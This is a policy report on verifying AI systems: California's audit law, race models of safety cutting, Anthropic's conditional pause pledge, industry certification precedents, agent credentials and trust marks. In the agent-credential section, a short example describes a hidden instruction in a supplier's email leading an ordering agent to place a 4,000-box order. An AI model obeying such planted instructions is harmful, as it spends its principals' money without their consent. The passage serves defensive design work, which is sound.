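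The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also pointed out that the bill doesn't say who identifies a standard or how. A company audited in December 2026 therefore cannot know whether the audit will ever count.

The sentence may still persuade some firms to join. The Business Software Alliance feared that companies would get audits defensively, in case a court asked why they had none. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself be used to prove negligence. The signed text is narrower and says only that the chapter does not create liability solely for failing to comply with a standard. For anyone who wants more audits, these defensive audits are the law's main attraction, though lawyers may steer anxious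 companies towards the cheapest audit that looks respectable.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents independent verification as a trade in which companies volunteer and earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". California's law provides little of that clarity. A better trade might limit legal protection to harm that a careful company could not have prevented. Brundage and colleagues think the case for legal protection is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model and even the best precautions would not have stopped the misuse. They warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

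### Why racing firms cut safety

The calculation so far has treated delay as an ordinary cost. If the first company to reach some capability takes most of the rewards, a firm that is delayed even briefly could lose nearly all of them.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race with n teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

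Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Safety settles where the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

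The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2. At a higher μ, skill would matter more and teams would gain less by cutting safety.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. Adding teams makes it more dangerous here, although the effect can reverse if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Surprisingly, information also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

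This is at most a weak argument against publishing capability scores in audit reports, because developers already know a lot about one another and the table shows little difference between knowing one's own capability and knowing everyone's.

The model leaves out most of what a verification standard could change. In it, teams choose their safety level once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and there are no customers, courts or auditors. Armstrong and colleagues say that teams could agree to take more care than each would alone, but they don't model how such an agreement would last.

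*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a newer race model to the White House accord. In that model, the accord's audits can increase companies' safety effort but do not slow the race, and a voluntary promise to go slower would not hold. If audits made safety research more productive, companies would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would cancel 26–34% of the gain. An estimate that ignored this response would therefore overstate the benefit.

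### Promises with a penalty for breaking them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether firms in a race can make promises that last. In its model, pairs of firms compete for a large prize and develop either safely or unsafely. Safe development is slower and costs more, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose all it has gained.

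In the paper's main example, unsafe firms work 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is 50%, the average payoffs per round are as follows:

- If both firms are safe, each gets 51.
- If both are unsafe, each gets 38.5.
- If only one is unsafe, it gets 76.2 and the safe firm gets 0.6.

Both firms would prefer that both work safely rather than both take the risk, but each is tempted to cheat. With these speeds, this conflict exists when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, firms choose safety without any rules. Below it, both do better by taking the risk, and a regulator that punished all unsafe work would make them worse off.

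Regulators rarely know the risk in advance, so Han and colleagues model a voluntary commitment. Before the race, two firms can agree to develop safely. If either refuses, neither is punished for taking risks. If both agree and one then cheats, the other firm or an outside institution slows the cheater down.

A firm can protect itself by being safe only with partners that commit to safety. If a partner openly refuses, both firms take risks and each gets a payoff of 38.5, less than the 51 each would get if both committed. A firm that broke its promise would still get 76.2 if nobody punished it. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7, so the honest firm moves ahead. Han and colleagues find that agreements backed by sanctions produce much more safety than punishment alone when firms are tempted to take risks even though both would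 do better by being safe. The agreements do this without suppressing risk-taking when it benefits both firms.

The "gain" in this model leaves out harm to others, which is a large omission. After a disaster, a risk-taking firm loses only its own winnings. At a risk of 10%, two unsafe firms get 69.3 each, so recklessness is the better choice in the model, but it would be absurd to accept a 10% chance of a pandemic on those grounds. The model also assumes that a firm can tell when its partner has cheated. Real AI companies often can't, so a verification standard would have to make cheating detectable.

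The follow-up paper *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges that the model treats development as either safe or unsafe. Real firms can choose anything in between. The model also has developers commit in pairs, which is easier than getting a dozen of them to agree.

Firms' beliefs about how dangerous the technology is should also matter. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) summarises a related model by Domingos and Han. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most common strategy is to always act unsafely. At 60%, it is to start unsafely and then copy the other player, and at 90%, it is to start safely and then copy. An audit that convinced developers of a serious danger could therefore make them more willing to cooperate, even if it brought them no customers.

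### Anthropic makes its promise to pause conditional

Anthropic used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and Risk Reports about its models.

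Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that caused alarm.

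The race model supports both Anthropic's reasoning and the worry about it. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level in the model is its lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, that team runs a 70% risk of disaster. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead follows much the same rule, so its promise restrains it least in a close race, when the risk is highest. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. A promise to pause if named rivals also pause, with an outsider checking all of them, would be closer to the agreements Han and colleagues describe.

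Seven months later, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, without waiting for its rivals. The two decisions are consistent if letting evaluators in sets a company back far less in a race than stopping does. Designers of a standard can probably get individual firms to accept inspection well before they can get any of them to accept a delay.

### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

Two environmental programmes provide evidence on whether membership changes what firms do.

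The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept safety and environmental codes. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outside checks on whether members followed the codes, and it did not expel those that failed to.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government. They found no sign that the programme made members improve faster, and members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members after allowing for differences such as size and type of production. Larger and dirtier firms were more likely to join. King and Lenox conclude that industry self-regulation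 is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the group's reputation while leaving the work to others.

This does not prove that membership made any firm pollute more, because firms that expected to improve slowly may have had the most to gain from the programme's reputation. Either way, a customer who used the membership list to choose a supplier would have favoured firms that were improving less.

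ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental impact, has a better record. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after the study adjusted for each facility's past pollution and legal violations, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. No such adjustment is perfect, so some of the difference may still reflect which facilities chose to join.

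That result is surprising at first, because ISO 14001 sets no limits on pollution. It requires a facility to have goals, procedures and records. But an outside auditor has to confirm that these exist, comes back regularly, and can withdraw the certificate. Potoski and Prakash call this a "weak sword" because the audit results are not public and the main punishment is losing the certificate. Responsible Care members faced even less enforcement in the years King and Lenox studied.

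The outside audit is the most likely reason for the different results, but the programmes also differed in what firms got from joining. A chemical company had to accept Responsible Care to belong to its trade association, so it might join for the association's lobbying and contacts. A factory that sought ISO 14001 wanted the certificate itself, sometimes because a customer demanded it, as Ford and General Motors did of their suppliers. Losing the certificate, otherwise a weak punishment, could then mean losing the customer.

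The Paris Call resembles early Responsible Care because it has neither penalties nor a fixed schedule of outside checks. The White House accord comes closer to ISO 14001 because it requires an outside auditor, but it doesn't penalize companies that ignore the auditor's findings. A large customer could change that without rewriting the accord by asking each signatory for the auditor's conclusions before renewing its contract.

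## Make verified and unverified systems work together

A customer that asks its suppliers for an auditor's conclusions has to decide how to treat suppliers that have none. AI agents will face this decision constantly, because they book, buy and look things up through systems that nobody has verified. A verified system's fallback is what it does when another system cannot prove that it has been verified. The choice of fallback affects how much protection adopters get and whether others have a reason to adopt the standard.

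### One request from a verified agent

Suppose a clinic's verified AI agent wants to order 40 boxes of an antibiotic through a wholesaler's ordering tool. Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI agents to outside software. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The order should go through five steps:

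1. The agent presents a credential, a digitally signed statement of who it is, whom it acts for and what it may do. To be useful for a verification standard, the credential would also have to name the audited version of the agent and the date when the audit lapses.
2. The tool checks the signature, the expiry date, whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential, and whether the caller is the agent that received it.
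3. The tool checks the order itself. The clinic may have allowed its agent to look up stock but not to spend more than $500.
4. The agent checks the tool in the same way, since a fake tool could take the clinic's money.
5. If either side has no valid proof, the other applies its fallback.

Surapani and colleagues think the third check should happen at every tool call, rather than once when the agent signs in. If an agent reads a supplier's email that contains a hidden instruction to order 4,000 boxes, it would place that order with a valid credential, so checking the agent's identity wouldn't prevent it.

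For the fifth step, the wholesaler has three basic options. It can refuse an unverified agent. It can limit the agent's permissions, for example by letting it look up stock but having an employee confirm each order. Or it can proceed as usual and record that the agent was unverified.

Refusing gives the most protection but cuts off most partners while coverage is low. Proceeding with a record loses no partners but gives them no reason to adopt. The table shows both problems in an invented example. Every firm trades equally with every other, a lost deal costs both sides the same, and limiting permissions reduces a deal's value by 30%. Getting verified costs a firm 10% of its total trade, and all adopters must use the same fallback.

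| Fallback | Trade lost at 10% coverage (adopter / non-adopter) | At 50% | At 80% | Joining pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 20% / 80% | 55% coverage |
| Limit permissions | 27% / 3% | 15% / 15% | 6% / 24% | 67% coverage |
| Proceed with a record | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | Never |

A firm that joins under the strict rule regains its trade with adopters, a share c equal to coverage, but loses the remaining 1 − c because it must now refuse non-adopters. Its net gain is 2c − 1, which exceeds the 10% cost only when coverage is above 55%. A strict fallback can therefore sustain an established standard but would probably stop a new one from spreading.

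There are two ways around this. An adopter can choose a fallback that burdens the other side more than itself, such as listing verified suppliers first when several are equally good. Or the strict rule can start with a firm that its partners need more than it needs them. If the wholesaler refuses one clinic, it loses one customer out of thousands, while the clinic may lose its only source of the drug. Web encryption and email authentication spread through these two methods.

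### Why a fallback should never be silent

A fallback is silent if it happens automatically and neither side notices. Silent fallbacks weaken a standard because anyone who can make the check fail can force both sides onto the weaker option, as in downgrade attacks on internet routing. Adopters also don't see the failures, so they believe they are protected and don't press their partners to improve.

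Email encryption shows how often this can happen. Many mail servers encrypt a message if the receiving server offers encryption and otherwise send it as plain text, without telling the sender. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric et al., 2015) found that in seven countries, more than 20% of the messages sent to Gmail arrived unencrypted because network equipment had interfered with the offer of encryption. In Tunisia, the figure was 96%. Some of that equipment may have been installed to scan for viruses.

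Refusing every unencrypted connection would have prevented this, but a lot of mail would have been lost. The web has a less disruptive remedy, HTTP Strict Transport Security, standardised in 2012. It lets a website make browsers use only encrypted connections to that site for a set period, such as a year. If encryption is missing on the next visit, the browser treats this as an error and doesn't fall back to an unencrypted connection. The first visit is still exposed, so browser makers also ship a list of sites whose owners have asked for encryption to be required from the start.

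The clinic's agent could follow the same rule. If the wholesaler's tool presented a valid credential yesterday but has none today, the agent should stop and alert an employee. If the tool has never had a credential, the agent would use the ordinary fallback. A public register of verified tools could protect the first contact, as the browser makers' list does. Each use of the fallback should go into a log that the agent's owner reads, because a sudden increase may mean that someone is interfering with the checks.

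### HTTPS: free certificates, then warnings

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and uses a certificate to check that the site controls its web address. Twenty years after HTTPS was introduced in the mid-1990s, browsers still loaded fewer than 40% of web pages over it. Site owners usually had to pay for a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it, while most of the benefit went to their visitors.

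Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, removed most of that cost. In December 2015, it opened a service issuing free certificates. The site's own software automatically proves control of the address, installs the certificate and renews it. Let's Encrypt reports, based on Firefox browser data, that the share of pages loaded over HTTPS reached 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. In the same period, the number of websites it served grew from 46 million to 192 million.

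Browser makers increased the pressure in stages. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In October it extended the label to any unencrypted page where a user typed something, and in July 2018 to all unencrypted pages. Browser makers also withdrew some features from unencrypted sites, such as access to the user's location.

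The effects of the two measures are hard to separate. The increase to 58% came while Chrome was warning only about pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, so free certificates probably mattered more in those years. But Google had announced in September 2016 that it would eventually label every unencrypted page, and some owners surely switched in advance. The measures also depended on each other, because a warning on every small club's website would have looked like extortion if the club had to pay $100 a year to remove it.

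A warning is also a low-risk fallback for the browser maker. The page still loads, so users have no reason to change browsers, while the site's owner has to explain the label to visitors. Google waited much longer to take its strictest step, making unencrypted sites harder to open, and by then the change would affect very few visits. It announced in October 2025 that, from October 2026, Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any unencrypted public site. At the time of the announcement, Google estimated that 95–99% of Chrome's page loads used HTTPS, a level reached around 2020 that had barely changed since.

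Free certificates worked because software can do the check, which establishes only who controls a web address, though many people think the browser's padlock symbol means more. AI audits will stay expensive because software can't interview a developer's staff or judge whether its safety tests were any good. But the software that issues, renews and checks AI credentials could be free, and a small tool operator would then have no technical excuse for ignoring them.

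### DMARC: from monitoring to rejection

DMARC is a standard against forged email. Anyone can write a bank's address in the "From" line of a message. Two older methods help the receiving server to detect this: a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain (SPF), and a digital signature on each message (DKIM). DMARC, which Google, Yahoo, PayPal and other companies released in 2012, ties these checks to the address that the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner publish a policy for messages that fail:

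- **None:** the receiver treats the message as usual and sends the owner regular reports about failures.
- **Quarantine:** the receiver treats the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder.
- **Reject:** the receiver refuses the message.

The owner is supposed to go through these policies in order because few organisations know everyone who sends mail in their name. Suppose a company sends 100,000 messages a day, and the reports show that 2,000 fail, including 1,500 from the firm that runs its payroll. If the company had started with "reject", its employees would have stopped getting payslips. Instead, the company fixes the payroll firm's settings, which cuts the failures to 500, then moves to "quarantine" and finally to "reject".

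Yahoo caused this sort of damage in April 2014, when it switched its users' addresses to "reject" almost overnight to stop a wave of forgeries. Mailing lists often alter messages and forward them under the author's address, so messages that Yahoo users sent through such lists now failed the check, and other providers refused them.

Few owners adopted DMARC without outside pressure. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 1.1% of more than 700,000 mail servers had a DMARC policy in 2015.

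Gmail and Yahoo changed this in February 2024 by setting conditions for bulk senders, which Gmail defined as those that send at least 5,000 messages a day to its users. These senders had to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and keep spam complaints low. Gmail also gradually tightened how it handled mail that broke the rules, beginning with temporary errors for a small part of it and starting to reject some in April. Shops and newspapers needed to reach Gmail's users, and Gmail did not depend on any single sender.

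Google later reported that its users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. EasyDMARC checked 1.8 million popular domains and found that the share with a DMARC policy rose from 27% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. The company sells DMARC tools and so gains from interest in the subject, but the policies are public and anyone can count them.

But only 7.7% of those domains had reached "reject". The two providers' rule accepts "none", so a sender can comply while receivers deliver forgeries as before. Internet routing had the same gap between networks that sign their records and networks that filter. An AI buyer who demands "a credential" without saying what must follow from it would probably get the same result.

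The US government avoided this problem with its own domains. In October 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to publish at least a "none" policy within 90 days and to reach "reject" within a year. A rollout for AI agents could use a similar schedule. For the first six months, tool operators would only record which callers lack credentials and notify the agents' owners. They would then limit what those callers can do, and after a year block them from risky actions such as payments. Whoever sets the schedule should publish all the dates at the start, or many operators will never move beyond recording.

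### Agent credentials in late 2026

No single agent credential yet covers all five steps of the clinic's order. *AI Identity* (2026) compares the existing standards, most of them written for ordinary software. The table draws mainly on that comparison, which dates from April.

| Standard | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets one program use another on somebody's behalf | Chains of several agents; how permissions relate to an agent's abilities |
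| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Short-lived credentials that identify a running program | What the program may do |
| MCP | Connects agents to tools, with sign-in based on OAuth 2.1 | Identity, which is outside its scope by design |
| A2A (from Google) | Helps agents find one another, with signed descriptions | All decisions about identity and permission |
| AIMS (a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force) | Combines existing standards and covers an agent's whole life cycle | Important security questions |

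SPIFFE and WIMSE are the most mature standards for proving identity. But *Before the Tool Call* (2026) points out that their credentials establish who an agent is, not which actions it may take in a given call. That paper proposes its own standard to fill the gap, which could bias its assessment, but *AI Identity* reaches the same conclusion.

MCP's sign-in proves less than a tool operator might assume. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that one of its security steps confirms that the program finishing a sign-in is the one that began it, but not what that program is. MCP now identifies an agent by a web address that the agent controls. The address helps an operator recognise the same agent again, but it proves only about as much as a free web certificate. The paper adds that a decentralised identifier, another kind of credential, cannot show whether someone has modified the agent since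 the identifier was issued.

A developer can replace the model behind an agent the day after the audit, and the tool operator can't see the change from outside. One solution is for credentials to expire after a few days and for the issuer to renew them only if the developer confirms that the audited version is still in use. The issuer has to trust the developer's confirmation unless an auditor can check the release records.

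Chains of agents are harder still. Suppose the clinic's agent asks a purchasing service's agent to place the order. *AIP* (2026), which also proposes a new protocol, notes that OAuth verifies only the last link. The wholesaler would know that the purchasing agent had permission to call the tool, but would have no record that the clinic had approved the order or had asked for 40 boxes rather than 400. Surapani and colleagues identify a related gap, the lack of limits on the combined effect of many small permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to spend $500 per order could place 100 orders.

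The largest technology companies are doing much of the work. *Before the Tool Call* lists the founding members of the Linux Foundation's body for agent infrastructure as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. As of March 2026, none of the body's working groups had started work on how to approve an agent's action before it happens.

Government guidance is at an early stage. In the United States, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would adapt existing identity standards and look for ways to trace each action to an agent and then to the person who gave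 it permission. The draft concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk scheduled for 10 November on NIST's next steps.

Even a finished standard would need thousands of tool operators to install it, and they have little to gain. Suppose a wholesaler spends $30,000 a year to check credentials and limit what agents may do. The checks prevent 40 bad orders a year that would cost $2,000 each, or $80,000 in total. But the clinics would have borne $1,800 of each loss and the wholesaler only $200, so the wholesaler saves $8,000 and ends up $22,000 worse off. These figures are invented, but operators will face the same problem wherever they do the checking and others bear most of the losses.

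The wholesaler would install the checks if its contracts made it bear half of each loss from a bad order, because the checks would then save it $40,000. A cloud provider could also lower the cost of the checks by running them for hundreds of tools at once. At $5,000 per tool, the wholesaler would save more than it spent, even under its current contracts. Let's Encrypt did roughly this for websites. A shared service is probably the quicker solution for agents, because a few companies can build one without renegotiating thousands of contracts.

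### How one audit can serve several authorities

A developer that sells in several countries has a similar problem to the clinic's agent. The developer has passed an audit under one set of rules, and an authority elsewhere has to decide whether to accept the result. If every authority insists on its own full audit, auditors, who are already scarce, will spend much of their time repeating one another's work.

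Suppose three authorities each want an audit that takes 10 person-months, 6 of which go into gathering the same evidence about the same models. Three separate audits take 30 person-months. If auditors gather the evidence only once, the total falls to 6 + 3 × 4 = 18 person-months, which frees a year of one auditor's time for other work. To share the work this way, the authorities need evidence in a form they can all use, auditors they all consider competent, and an agreement to accept one another's results.

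The software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, already gives software makers a shared format for part of the evidence. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors extended SPDX, one format for these lists, to cover AI models and datasets. They considered 103 possible fields and adopted 36, including fields for a model's origin, training data and known limitations.

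The group made only five fields compulsory for models and six for datasets, to make the format easy to adopt. It chose the fields that real projects were most likely to have already. This is sensible for a new format, but two developers can both fill in valid forms that give an auditor very different amounts of information. An authority that wants to rely on the format should therefore publish a list of the optional fields it needs.

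An open group of volunteers wasn't obviously faster than a formal standards body. Rajbahadur and colleagues say an ISO/IEC standard takes 24 to 36 months. Their own group formed in 2021 and released its extension in April 2024. The group did test drafts on users along the way, and an industrial case study found that the format could be used to produce parts of the documents that developers otherwise write by hand. Competing formats exist, so a developer may still have to supply the same facts twice.

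A bill of materials contains the developer's own statements. Authorities in different countries also have to trust the auditor who checks those statements. Accreditation is meant to provide that trust by having a recognised body examine an auditor's skills and methods before the auditor examines anyone else. Without it, an authority in Paris would have to investigate each Californian auditor itself.

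### The Common Criteria arrangement and its ceiling

IT security has had an international system of this kind for more than 25 years. The Common Criteria are a standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to examine its product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

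Certificates come with an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which measures how thorough the examination was, much as AI Assurance Levels do. A product at level 4 was examined more thoroughly than one at level 2, but it isn't necessarily more secure.

Members don't have to recognise every certificate. Under the May 2000 version of the arrangement, they recognised certificates up to EAL 4. The current version replaced it in September 2014. Members now recognise assurance only up to EAL 2, plus the maker's procedures for repairing flaws, unless the certificate follows a collaborative protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements for one type of product. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, sets out the current limits.

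If a German firewall has an EAL 4 certificate but doesn't follow a shared profile, Japan's authority would accept the certificate only as evidence of an EAL 2 evaluation. The manufacturer paid for the deeper examination, but it may have to persuade each customer outside Germany of the examination's value.

The Common Criteria arrangement lowered the highest level of evaluation covered by mutual recognition. Its Management Committee explained in its *Vision Statement* that it wanted to make ordinary commercial products more secure without severely affecting their price or delaying their release. It also wanted comparable, reproducible results, and it concluded that mutual recognition should rest on a common level that the shared profiles could achieve. Deeper evaluations depend more on an individual laboratory's judgment, so they are probably harder to accept from an unfamiliar laboratory.

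The shared profiles need continuous work. Technical communities write a profile for each type of product and specify the tests, so that two laboratories should reach the same result. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the drive encryption community invited comments on revisions to individual tests until 8 December 2025.

Countries can take part without having their own laboratories. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them, as Cyprus has done since August 2025. Members that issue certificates have to let experts from other members observe their work before they start issuing and periodically afterwards. Manufacturers can choose where to apply, so without these checks a single careless authority could supply everyone with worthless certificates.

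A smaller group of countries can agree to recognise higher assurance levels. Several European countries have long recognised one another's certificates up to EAL 4 in general, and up to EAL 7 for smart cards and similar devices. They had laboratories with comparable skills in those fields, and industries that needed the higher levels.

Authorities that want mutual recognition for AI audits should expect it to cover only shallow audits too, perhaps a few weeks of testing with standard methods. Deeper audits involve trade secrets and abilities with military uses, which governments are reluctant to let foreign auditors see. A few close allies might recognize deeper audits for particular risks, such as biological ones. A certificate for one version of a firewall can remain useful for years. AI models change faster, so authorities would also have to agree on how much a developer may change a model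 before its certificate lapses.

### A developer under three sets of rules

Suppose an American developer operates in California, has signed both the White House accord and the EU code, and hires an auditor by 31 December 2026 to satisfy the accord. How much of the auditor's work could it use elsewhere?

The accord gives the auditor little guidance because the signatories have not yet agreed on common standards. The one-page document names no auditors and creates no government certificate, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it specifies no single testing method. The developer can therefore design this audit however it likes, and would be wise to make it meet the stricter rules elsewhere.

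California's AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out covered audits. These audits examine only the controls needed to comply with state law. The law does not limit registration to Californian firms.

The law is stricter about independence than the accord. Auditors may not examine their own work or have business interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though they may charge a reasonable fee for the audit. They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a position of responsibility at the company in the area being audited. Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models and also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, would have to show that this relationship doesn't impair its judgment before it could conduct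 a covered audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

To register, an auditor has to submit its methods, certifications and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. Unlike accreditation, however, registration doesn't legally require the state to test whether the auditor is competent. The state can remove auditors that break the rules, after giving them a chance to correct the problem. The registry must also display a statement that the state doesn't endorse the auditors it lists. A European authority could use the registry to learn whom to contact and what an auditor claims to do, but it couldn't rely on California having checked the auditor's skills.

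The audit report is more promising for reuse. It must give the audit's scope, the results with supporting documents, and possible remedies for each deficiency. It must also list what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access, which another authority would need to know before relying on the rest. The auditor has to keep the documents for at least 10 years. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to another authority, so the developer could choose to share only favorable reports.

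The table shows what the developer could do with the accord audit that it commissions in December 2026.

| Part of the audit | For the EU code | For a covered audit in California from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for a particular model | Usable as evidence if the tests cover the risks in the code | Of little use, since the model will probably be obsolete |
| Description of internal controls | Mostly usable | Usable if updated, for controls that state law requires |
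| Choice of auditor | The developer must show that the evaluator is qualified and independent | The auditor must be registered and meet the state's independence rules |
| The auditor's conclusion | Not automatically accepted | Not usable; the report needs a signed statement that the audit followed the new law |

Evidence produced under one of the three sets of rules could therefore be reused under another much more easily than the conclusion drawn from it. None of the three obliges an authority to accept a conclusion reached under another, so this is reuse rather than mutual recognition. The EU's AI Act does leave room for mutual recognition. For high-risk uses of AI, it allows the EU to authorise testing bodies from another country if the EU has an agreement with that country, and such an agreement could work like the CCRA.

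From 2029, the developer could save more by hiring one registered auditor for all three purposes at once. The auditor would test the models and controls once and write a common report with a short supplement for each set of rules. The developer should put this in the contract from the start, including permission to show the full report to every authority, because that permission is much harder to get after an audit has found something embarrassing.

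A single audit also means that one auditor's mistake affects every authority. Each authority could guard against this by running a few of its own tests on a sample of developers. If its results differ from the common report, it should warn the other authorities and stop relying on the auditor's work until someone explains the difference.

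## Say what a safety mark does not cover

An authority that accepts a shared audit can ask for the full report. Most other people see only a mark, meaning any public sign that a system or company has been verified, such as a certificate, a label or a place on a list of signatories. A mark leaves out nearly everything in the report, so readers have to guess what the auditor looked at. They can go wrong in three ways:

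- They read the mark as wider than the check. A hospital sees that an auditor has certified how a developer protects data, and assumes that the developer's chatbot gives correct doses.
- They treat unmarked systems as safe because others were checked. A regulator names five chatbots that failed a test, and a clinic buys a sixth that nobody has tested.
- They treat a whole industry as verified because its leaders are. A minister hears that the best-known developers have hired auditors, and drops a plan to inspect the software that small firms sell to schools.

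### When a mark points the wrong way

The table compares a careful check with a lax one for 1,000 AI systems, of which 700 are safe and 300 are not. These figures and those in the later worked examples are invented. The careful check catches most unsafe systems. The lax check is easy to pass, and the firms with the most to hide want its mark most. Many safe firms don't seek it because their customers already trust them.

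| | Careful check | Lax check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that obtain the mark | 75%, or 525 | 55%, or 385 |
| Unsafe systems that obtain the mark | 25%, or 75 | 75%, or 225 |
| Chance that a marked system is safe | 525 of 600, or 87.5% | 385 of 610, or 63% |
| Chance that an unmarked system is safe | 175 of 400, or 44% | 315 of 390, or 81% |

With the lax check, a buyer who insists on the mark does worse than one who picks at random (70%), and much worse than one who avoids marked systems.

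A mark is evidence that a system is safe only if safe systems obtain it more often than unsafe ones. Edelman (2009) derives this condition in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The condition doesn't depend on the overall share of systems that are safe, which nobody knows for AI. A regulator could therefore test a mark by collecting systems that later proved safe or unsafe and comparing the share of each group that had it.

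What a missing mark means depends on how many systems the auditors examined. Suppose they do the careful check but have time for only 200 randomly chosen systems out of the 1,000.

| Status | Systems | Chance of being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Examined and marked | 120 | 87.5% |
| Examined and refused the mark | 80 | 44% |
| Never examined | 800 | 70% |

A buyer who knows only that a system has no mark should put its chance of being safe at 68%, since 595 of the 880 unmarked systems are safe. That average combines systems that failed the examination with systems that nobody examined, and the two groups have different chances of being safe. Examining the other 200 systems did not change how safe the 800 unexamined ones are.

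### Websites with a trust certificate

In the 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of online trust certificates, for a seal to display on their pages. Edelman found that sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than other popular sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave every sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers, which it then scanned for spyware.

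| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

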